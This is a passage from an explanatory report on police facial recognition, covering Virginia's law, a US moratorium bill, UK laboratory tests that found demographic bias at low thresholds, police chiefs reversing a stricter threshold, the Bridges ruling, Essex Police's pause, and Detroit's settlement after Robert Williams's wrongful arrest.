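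The reply is logically sound, but Virginia's history suggests that it offers limited political protection. The 2021 act was based on legislative authorisation, control over the system and warrants, with no mention of accuracy, and the legislature still replaced it a year later. Campaigners also have a practical reason to cite error rates, because a wrongful arrest is easier to explain to an undecided legislator than a loss of anonymity, but this is risky if error rates are the only reason for a ban that legislators remember.

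The association argued that score-based rules are better policy. A ban treats the best and worst algorithms alike and gives up the benefits of both. The law that replaced Virginia's ban also brought the State Police under rules for the first time, required public reports and made misuse a crime. A legislature that accepts police searches in principle has good reason to prefer this approach, because a purchasing rule can exclude bad products and reward vendors that fix them.

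Virginia's version was too weak to do much of that. The association itself acknowledged that NIST's programme was "not currently configured to establish or certify an accuracy standard". A better rule would cap the false positive rate for every group, at the threshold police use and with the kind of pictures they have. It would apply to the exact version in use and suspend approval if that version failed a later test. The rule would still address only the objection about mistakes, and legislators would have to decide how much searching to allow the police when the software works.

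### The federal moratorium bill

Some members of Congress have kept trying for a ban. On 25 September 2026, Representatives Rashida Tlaib, Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley and Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would prohibit federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). An agency could use such a system only with explicit authorisation from Congress, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026).

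The bill therefore resembles Virginia's 2021 act in that a vote would end the halt, regardless of test scores. It would also press states and cities to pass matching bans by withholding some federal grants from those that didn't, as Mills reported. The 2021 version barred courts from using information that agencies had collected in violation of the act and let individuals sue, according to Pramila Jayapal's office (2021).

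The bill's sponsors have argued from both civil liberties and test results. *Pressley, Jayapal, Markey, Merkley Lead Colleagues on Bill to Ban Government Use* (2023), from Ayanna Pressley's office, put privacy and civil liberties first and then mentioned disproportionate harm to marginalised communities. In 2026, according to Mills, the sponsors relied on two new lawsuits over wrongful arrests and on NIST's 2019 finding that algorithms produced far more false positives for Asian and African American people than for white people. That finding was almost seven years old and did not apply to every algorithm, so an opponent could answer it by citing a newer leaderboard and choosing a product that did well on it.

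The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a narrower bill that Markey, Merkley and others introduced in February 2026, avoids that weakness. It would stop immigration officers from acquiring or using face recognition. EPIC (2026) endorsed the bill, objecting that ICE gives people no way to opt out and keeps their data for 15 years. A better score in NIST's test would not change either practice.

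## What happened after a British test found bias in the national police database?

Virginia's purchasing rule set a minimum for how often an algorithm found the right person, but no limit on false matches. In Britain, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test that measured both for the algorithm used in the Police National Database. It found that false matches were much more common for some groups than for others. Police chiefs made the system stricter in response, but reversed the change a month later.

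All police forces in England and Wales run retrospective searches, using pictures from sources such as CCTV, doorbells and social media, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The software compares each picture with custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. An operator checks the results and passes any match to the investigating officers, according to POST. Police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024.

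### How the laboratory tested the algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory tested a product from Cognitec using photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76 (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The volunteers were either actors and extras from agencies or police cadets under 18. The photographs included custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

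The testers added the volunteers' portraits to a database of about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. The database had about 30,000 images each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The testers then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 with it left out.

Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The laboratory also measured false positive and miss rates at five thresholds. The table shows these rates as expected false matches and misses per 1,000 searches.

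| Threshold | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women | False matches, everyone | Misses, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 | 326 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 | 131 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. By age, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

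*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio is uncertain. At the 0.8 setting, the rate for white volunteers has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that every false match among them involved the same person. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Even so, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.75, where there were more errors, Black volunteers had about ten times as many false matches as white volunteers.

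Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) fell to 91.9%. The rate also varied by group, at 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise on these photographs, because it removed more than nine-tenths of the false matches that remained at 0.8 and added only 16 misses per 1,000 searches.

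### From the test to real searches

The laboratory's rates do not apply directly to police work, because the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database. It has more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey. If comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 2.7% in the test database would rise to about 94% in the real one. Some algorithms that NIST tested in 2019 avoided most of this increase, but the laboratory did not test Cognitec's algorithm on 19 million images.

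The photographs were also better than many that police have. Faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledged that picture quality can change the similarity scores, so police might need different thresholds for different kinds of pictures.

A false match in a retrospective search mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the software returns, because they could become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. That person is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the police's picture. The laboratory therefore pointed out that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

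Its own figures show that the bias still matters. It estimated whose faces would wrongly top the list of matches, at a threshold of 0.7, if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women would account for 9% of these faces, although they made up only about 1% of arrests, while white men would account for 29%, although they made up 69% of arrests. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because one in six images in the test database showed a Black woman, which is likely a much higher share than in police databases.

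### Raising and lowering the threshold

The published report is dated October 2025, but police chiefs knew the main findings more than a year earlier. Most of this sequence comes from documents that Wilding and Boffey saw:

- 2022: Home Office tests of an updated search algorithm found seven times as many correct matches as before. They also found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups.
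- September 2024: Police chiefs learned from a review by the laboratory that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, ordered a higher threshold.
- The following month: The council reversed the order after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.
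- Late November 2025: The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned about the bias.
- Early December 2025: The Home Office published the laboratory's report as it launched a consultation on a new law.

The test changed how police used the system, but only for about a month. The evidence that the finding changed a decision is much better here than for the American companies that halted sales in 2020, because the council's internal documents link the higher threshold to the bias and its reversal to complaints from police forces. According to the documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

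### What did the police lose?

The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". How serious the loss was depends on whether the missing matches were correct.

Two hypothetical examples fit the council's figures equally well, one in which most of the lost leads are wrong and one in which most are right.

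| Per 1,000 searches | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong leads lost: searches returning the right person | 120 | 110 |
| Mostly wrong leads lost: searches returning only wrong people | 440 | 30 |
| Mostly right leads lost: searches returning the right person | 540 | 135 |
| Mostly right leads lost: searches returning only wrong people | 20 | 5 |
| Searches returning anyone, in both examples | 560 | 140 |

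In the first example, the higher threshold removes 410 false leads and ten correct ones, so the complaints are mainly about losing bad information. In the second, it removes 15 false leads and 405 correct ones, which seriously damages investigations.

The laboratory's results and the size of the national database both favour the first example. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only 8% of the correct matches. But a blurred CCTV picture may get a low score even against the right person, so a stricter threshold could remove many more correct matches in practice than in the laboratory. The forces also described the tactic as "once effective", which is some evidence that the leads had been useful.

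The figures that Wilding and Boffey reported count possible matches without separating right from wrong ones. The council therefore relied on figures that could not show how much useful information police had lost when it reversed a measure against bias. Police could investigate this by sampling old searches and recording how many candidates turned out to be the right person.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the journalists, "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He is right if the forces objected mainly to having fewer names to look through. If the higher threshold excluded many correct matches to violent criminals, the police had a more serious argument, but they needed evidence for it.

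The council could also have tried a setting between the two. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because both the council and the Home Office refused to say which threshold police were using in December 2025. Their refusal also made it hard to interpret the Home Office's published summary, which described the algorithm as more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's test, those circumstances were the lower thresholds. If police normally used one of them, the bias would have affected their ordinary searches.

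### The regulator finds out

The ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about their use of data, but nobody had told it about the bias. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). She referred to "historical bias", although the algorithm was still in use.

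The delay mattered because the ICO could have asked the council to justify its reversal while the decision was recent. A separate watchdog, Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner William Webster, responded to the published findings by calling for relevant research to be published promptly. He suggested that the government consider how to keep regulators informed about known risks of bias.

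The ICO later audited police use of facial recognition and found lower compliance for retrospective searches than for live facial recognition. Checks on accuracy and bias were among the areas that needed urgent attention, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The findings came in August 2026, almost two years after police chiefs learned about the problem.

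### Does human review catch the mistakes?

The Home Office's main defence was human oversight. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that people were involved at every step and that police would take no further action without trained officers "carefully reviewing results". The department also argued that the technology protected the public by helping to catch serious criminals, and said it had already bought a better algorithm. As of November 2025, forces had not reported to the council any wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

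Human review reduces the harm from false matches. An operator can reject a face that is clearly wrong, and an investigator may find that the person was somewhere else at the time. But review may not reduce the inequality between groups. If reviewers rejected nine in ten false matches regardless of ethnicity or sex, the laboratory's rates at the 0.8 threshold would still leave about ten false matches per 1,000 searches for Black women and about 0.1 for white women, the same ratio as before. Reviewers would narrow that ratio only if they caught a larger share of the mistakes for the groups the software handles worst, and the laboratory did not test the reviewers.

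When it published the test results, the Home Office said it had asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used these searches. The inspectorate had already urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and recommended that they check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

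HMICFRS published its report on 11 November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results, which led to "inappropriate investigative action".

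Inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. Forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposed the people pictured to false matches. The inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings contradict the Home Office's assurance that trained officers would carefully review results before any action. They do not show how often review failed, because "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are not rates. Review may have caught the great majority of false matches, but the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that it did. Police did not always record their use of the system, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of the inspection from a company that sells face comparison software. If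 an officer doesn't record that a search produced a suspect's name, neither the suspect nor a later reviewer can easily trace a mistake to the software. The council's figure also excluded people police had questioned but not arrested.

Police used the system more after the 2024 finding. CaraComp reports that they ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, about 15% more than in 2024, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 216,000 searches, compared with about 41,000 at the 14% rate under the stricter threshold. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same kinds of searches, but the 74% rate makes it unlikely that police had gone back to the stricter threshold.

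Responding to the inspection, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, said that treating matches as evidence significantly increased the risk of arresting innocent people. Fussey pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, said police were committed to responsible use and were pleased that inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

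### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's promise of a better algorithm has stronger support. The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's software with the same volunteers, photographs and number of searches, and published the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec, with scores that run into the thousands. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches.

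Idemia's algorithm was also much fairer at thresholds where it did make mistakes. The table compares the two products at settings where they made similar overall numbers of false matches.

| Errors per 1,000 searches | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Idemia, threshold 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches, everyone | 27 | 20 |
| False matches, white | 0.4 | 15 |
| False matches, Asian | 40 | 24 |
| False matches, Black | 55 | 24 |
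| False matches, Black women | 99 | 38 |
| Misses, everyone | 10 | 0 |

The differences between demographic groups in Idemia's results at this setting were not statistically significant, but with only 60 Black women among the volunteers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. At a lower threshold, the software returned false matches in 5% of searches for people outside the database. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. Only the difference by age was statistically significant at that threshold, though a larger sample might have confirmed others. At a very strict threshold, the software missed significantly more women than men, and significantly more white and Black volunteers than Asian ones.

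The perfect result also depends on choosing a threshold after seeing which matches were correct. The highest score for a wrong person was 3051 and the lowest score for a right person was 3981, so any threshold between them gives no errors on these photographs. A stricter test would set the threshold first and then apply it to new photographs. In a database of 19 million images, some wrong faces would probably score above 3051, and a poor CCTV picture could bring the right person's score below 3981.

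In December 2025 the Home Office said the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", which was true only at some thresholds. By November 2026 it had called the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), an announcement that included no new error rates. The department had promised a further test in early 2026. Results from ordinary police pictures would give the claim better support.

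The new algorithm is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in operation during 2026, but according to the November 2026 announcement, forces could adopt it from 2027. Police will have used the old algorithm for more than two years after their chiefs learned about its bias. Raising the threshold, which required no new software, was an option throughout that time.

Police will face the same choice with Idemia's product. If they set its threshold within the range that worked perfectly in the laboratory's tests and then get too few leads, they will again be tempted to lower it. The laboratory warned that some groups could be more likely than others to appear in the results if the threshold is low enough to produce false matches.

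### A law on testing and oversight

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspection report came out, the government announced a new legal framework for police use of face recognition. The Home Office said it would make clear that any such technology must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor the police, and a legal code of practice would set rules for all forces. In "extreme cases" where a force broke the rules, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction against using the technology.

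The test results may have encouraged the government to include compulsory testing, but public reaction to them cannot have prompted the consultation, which opened as the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The department already knew about the bias and was also responding to wider demands for clear rules. Existing requirements were spread across what it called a "vast patchwork system", and HMICFRS found that the lack of a comprehensive statutory framework made it harder for forces to understand the legal basis for their searches.

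Compulsory independent testing would not by itself have prevented the events of 2024. The laboratory had already tested the algorithm, and the people who controlled the threshold had its findings. But they had no fixed limit on the difference between groups, and they reversed their response without telling the ICO or the public. A cap on each group's false match rate, which Virginia's law also lacked, would have set one. Police would also need to be required to send test results to the watchdog promptly and to justify any later change that made the inequality worse.

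The published plans, which the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes as "high-level proposals", leave most of this open. The new watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That could make it harder to keep a known problem from regulators. But an injunction depends on a breach of the rules, so a force with a low threshold would be unlikely to face one unless the law or the code limited false matches. It is also unclear how a power aimed at individual forces would apply when a national council sets the threshold and the Home Office is buying a replacement for the system.

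In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans, especially the watchdog's compliance powers. He asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law and which it would leave to the code of practice. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

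## When has a test led police to pause or restart live facial recognition?

Police chiefs reversed their response to bias in the Police National Database without having to justify the change to a court or regulator. By contrast, a force using live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, lost a court case in 2020 partly because it had never checked its software for bias. A later test helped two forces continue using the technology, and another led Essex Police to pause its use for a few months.

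### The Bridges judgment

South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Its cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in Cardiff city centre and again at a defence exhibition, although he was not on a watchlist. He sued the force with support from the campaign group Liberty, lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020.

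Part of the case concerned the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Because the duty governs how public bodies reach a decision rather than what they decide, Bridges had to show that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. He did not have to prove that it was, and the court saw no clear evidence of bias.

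The lower court had found "an air of unreality" in the argument that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, because nobody had shown that the force's software, NEC's NeoFace Watch, treated groups differently. The Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It said the duty exists so that public bodies do not overlook problems they have yet to notice, and that they must obtain the relevant information if they lack it. The force had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

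In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) saw the case as a question of who should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm. The court placed that burden on the police force. Bridges could hardly have tested the software himself, because NEC treated the make-up of its training data as a commercial secret.

One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts, and the officer concluded that he had seen no ethnic bias. But the system deleted the faces of people it did not match, so nobody knew how many people of each ethnicity had walked past the cameras. The false alert rate for everyone else would have been about three times the white rate if the crowd was 99.5% white, but about a seventh of the white rate if the crowd was 90% white.

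The court also rejected the defence that officers checked every match before acting. People make mistakes when they identify strangers, and checking individual matches does not show whether the software is biased. NEC's secrecy did not excuse the force, because a force cannot delegate the duty to its supplier. The fact that the force was only running a trial did not excuse it either, and the judges thought a trial made gathering this information more important, if anything.

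Bridges also won because officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, and because the force's data protection assessment was deficient. The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not forbid further use. The equality duty lets police decide how much weight to give a test result, provided they consider it properly. After the judgment, a force that never tested its software was taking a legal risk, but the court had set no threshold for the gap between groups that should make a force stop.

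### The 2023 test of NEC's software

A year after the judgment, the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding to test the software that it and South Wales Police were using. The National Physical Laboratory ran the tests, and *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, walked past police cameras during five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Police left the volunteers off the operational watchlist to avoid disrupting the officers' work. The laboratory later ran the saved video twice against its own watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' portraits on the list to see how often the software recognised them, and once without them to count false matches. Each run covered about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

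The table shows the results at five thresholds, with the same settings for detecting faces. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks and white volunteers 45%.

| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised a volunteer on the watchlist | Volunteers falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
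| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the higher number of false matches among Black volunteers was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was not significant at 0.6, the software's default, so Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.6 where operationally possible. A force that wants more alerts has a reason to set a lower one, as police chiefs did with the national database.

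The laboratory also tried looser face-detection settings at 0.6, which raised the recognition rate to 89%. The software then made 12 false matches in about 4,000 walks, or 0.3%. The test watchlist was about 18 times as large as a police watchlist of 10,000, so Mansfield divided the rate by 18 to estimate a rate of about 1 in 6,000 for the police watchlist. For a watchlist of 1,000, the estimate was 1 in 60,000. About 38,000 people passed the cameras on the busiest day of the test, so the rate for a watchlist of 10,000 would mean about six false alerts in a day.

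The test found no significant difference at 0.6, but it could easily have missed a real bias because there were so few errors. Only seven volunteers had false matches even at the looser settings, four of them Asian and three Black. Among volunteers on the watchlist, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. If the software treated everyone alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 5.1% of the time, which is just above the laboratory's 5% cut-off, so the gap was not counted as significant.

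Jeremy Vaughan, the chief constable of South Wales, overstated the evidence when he said the study confirmed that his force's use of the technology "does not discriminate" (Computer Weekly, *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition*). He also said the testing gave him confidence that the force was meeting its equality obligations, which suggests that the Bridges ruling had made a favourable test result valuable to police.

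The Met said the study had given it the confidence to resume live facial recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. The pause was probably short, since the force had used the cameras as recently as July 2022 and published the study's results the following spring. By the time of a parliamentary hearing in May 2023, it had used them three more times and reported no false alerts. The study helped the Met justify resuming, but the force commissioned it while already using the system, so it may have intended to continue anyway.

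At the hearing, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called the test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". NEC had told the court in the Bridges case that it typically released a new version of its algorithm every year. The test conditions were also favourable. All five days were bright and sunny, and the laboratory asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. Other forces could learn little from the results about software from a different supplier, such as the Corsight product that Essex Police used.

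### What the Cambridge study found in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024. It later commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to test the system during real deployments in Chelmsford, where 188 actors walked past the cameras. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and it recognised men more often than women.

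False matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the participants. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more out of six would be Black about 4% of the time. The researchers called the result unlikely to be due to chance alone. It is some evidence of bias, though six errors are too few to measure how large the bias is. Essex Police nevertheless wrote in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), its account of the tests, that neither this study nor a later one had found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

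The difference in correct recognition was a less familiar problem, because it affected people police were looking for. Suppose 100 Black people and 100 white people wanted for the same offence walk past a camera, and the software recognises 60 of the Black people and 45 of the white people. Even if police have good grounds for every arrest that follows, a wanted Black person is a third more likely to be caught than a white person wanted for the same offence. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said this warranted further investigation.

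Even when the system correctly finds wanted people, recognising Black people more often than others is unfair. Police could object that making it worse at recognising Black people would only help offenders escape, which is a good argument for improving recognition of everyone else instead. Essex's watchlists also include missing people and others at risk of harm, so a system that recognises women less often gives them less protection.

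### The pause and the second study

Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge report, but did not give the date in its account. The main steps were:

- By 20 November 2025: the force knew about the bias, and the Home Office had recommended a further study by the National Physical Laboratory, according to meeting notes from Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory body.
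- Probably late 2025: the force paused. It received the laboratory's report, which is dated March 2026, three months after the Cambridge one.
- During the pause: Corsight worked on the software. By March 2026, Essex Police believed that an update had corrected the problem, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*.
- 17 March 2026: the ICO revealed the pause in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).
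- By 20 March 2026: the force had decided to resume, as Big Brother Watch's *BBC – Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition* (2026) noted.

The Essex Police pause is the clearest case of a test stopping live facial recognition in Britain. The force said it paused because of the potential bias, and it did so before the ICO audited it and before the press covered the finding. The Bridges judgment probably helped prompt the test, since the force said "relevant case law" had informed its decision to commission independent studies. But the force had already been using the system on the public. Big Brother Watch said police had scanned 2.5 million people with a system they had not tested.

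For the second study, the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on the video from 2022. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reported an overall recognition rate of 89% at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale. The rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Part of the gap may have arisen because more Black volunteers attended on the day when the cameras worked best.

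At that threshold, a watchlist of 180,000 produced seven false alerts, involving three volunteers. At a threshold of 50, it produced 21, and the differences between groups became significant. The laboratory estimated that at 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, Black women would have a false alert rate of about 1 in 375. National police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, and the laboratory applied this figure to each group separately. It therefore judged the software inequitable at 50 with a watchlist of that size, but equitable at 55.

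Both studies found that the software recognised Black men at a higher rate than white men, so the second does not refute the first. The difference was statistically significant only in the first. The Cambridge researchers had also tested the system as Essex police used it in Chelmsford, where it recognised only about half of the people it should have. The laboratory's much higher rate came from London and Cardiff video, so it is weaker evidence of how well the Essex system worked. The ethics committee sensibly advised the force not to favour either report.

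Essex Police chose a threshold of 55. Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the police, had advised against a higher threshold because it would miss offenders who were a threat to the public. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 55 to 60 lowered the recognition rate from 89% to 87% and cut false alerts from seven to two. Either threshold was defensible because false alerts were already so rare, but neither would necessarily fix the difference in recognition that had caused the pause.

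The force also relied on a review of its past deployments, which found no sign of disparity after alerts, during interventions or in arrests. The review has much the same weakness as the figures South Wales Police used in the Bridges case. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, there is no alert to review. Essex Police does not routinely record the demographics of its watchlists, so it cannot normally calculate what share of each group the system misses. Repeating the Chelmsford test with the updated software would provide much better evidence that the problem had gone.

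### Who could have compelled the pause?

Nobody ordered Essex Police to stop. The ICO could have tried, because it can issue enforcement notices under data protection law. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO gave the Met a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026 over privacy failings linked to a different system, Auror. A court could also have intervened if somebody had sued, but when Bridges sued, he waited about two years for his judgment and received only a declaration.

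The ICO does not always test the software when it audits a force. Its 2025 police audit covered staff training, data retention and impact assessments, but did not focus on the technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Such an audit might show that a force had not tested for bias, but would be unlikely to detect any bias in the software.

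In March 2026 the ICO said that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist. By August it had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The forces may not have carried out the recommendations they accepted, and routine testing doesn't commit a force to stop using facial recognition after any particular result. The government's planned law on police facial recognition could add such a commitment.

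### Expansion and the case from arrests

The Essex finding did not slow the national expansion. In January 2026, while Essex was probably still paused, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that the number of police vans with live facial recognition would rise from 10 to 50. A fault in one supplier's software is a reason to test each system before sending out more vans, though not necessarily a reason to stop using another supplier's.

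Police justify expanding live facial recognition mainly by the number of arrests. The Met reported 962 in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them for offences against women and girls, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that the force had scanned more than 3 million people to make those arrests. The table compares arrests with faces scanned in several deployments.

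| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, February to July 2022 | 144,366 | 8 | 18,000 |
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 3,100 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Essex, from August 2024 | 2.5 million | over 120 | 21,000 |
| London rail trial, 2026 | over 500,000 | none directly | – |

The Met's results improved a lot after 2022, which supports its claim that the technology is useful to it. Better software, larger watchlists or better choices of location may each explain some of the improvement. The figures don't show how many of these people officers would have found anyway, or what else the same officers could have done with their time. Big Brother Watch cited a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex during or after deployments.

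The rail trial is hard to reconcile with the case for expanding live facial recognition everywhere. At the Met's rate for 2024–25, scanning 500,000 faces would have led to about 160 arrests. The rail police made none directly from the system, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The watchlist may have been too small, few wanted people may have passed the cameras, or the system may have missed them. Frequent false matches were not the problem, since there was only one.

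London expanded its use of the technology anyway, as Liang reported. The Met could reasonably give more weight to the arrests from its own Croydon pilot, which SC Media reported. But if arrests are the reason to expand, a trial that produced none should at least count against putting more cameras in stations until police can explain why it failed.

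## Do lawsuits, regulators and compulsory audits achieve more than published error rates?

Essex Police paused its face recognition cameras voluntarily and decided when to resume. In the United States, some users of face recognition have accepted rules that are harder to drop. A federal court can enforce limits that Detroit's police agreed to in 2024, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. New York City required employers to commission audits of their hiring software and publish the results, but researchers who looked for those audits found very few.

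### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a thief took watches from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned the driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. A detective put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, and a security worker who had seen only the video picked him out. Police arrested Williams in January 2020, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

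Williams sued in April 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. He also alleged that the city had no face recognition policy when police used the software in his case and had not trained officers in the dangers of misusing it. He could have made the same claims even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

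The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change in police procedure, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. It did not admit liability. The new rules, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), are unusually specific:

- Searches: police may search only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. They may use still images, including stills from video, but may not run the software on live or recorded video or on mobile devices.
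- Leads: two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before it goes to the investigator.
- Lineups: police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match alone. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- Arrests: a match and a lineup identification together are never enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Police need further independent evidence.
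- Disclosure: if prosecutors bring charges in a case that involved a search, police must give them the forms that record it.

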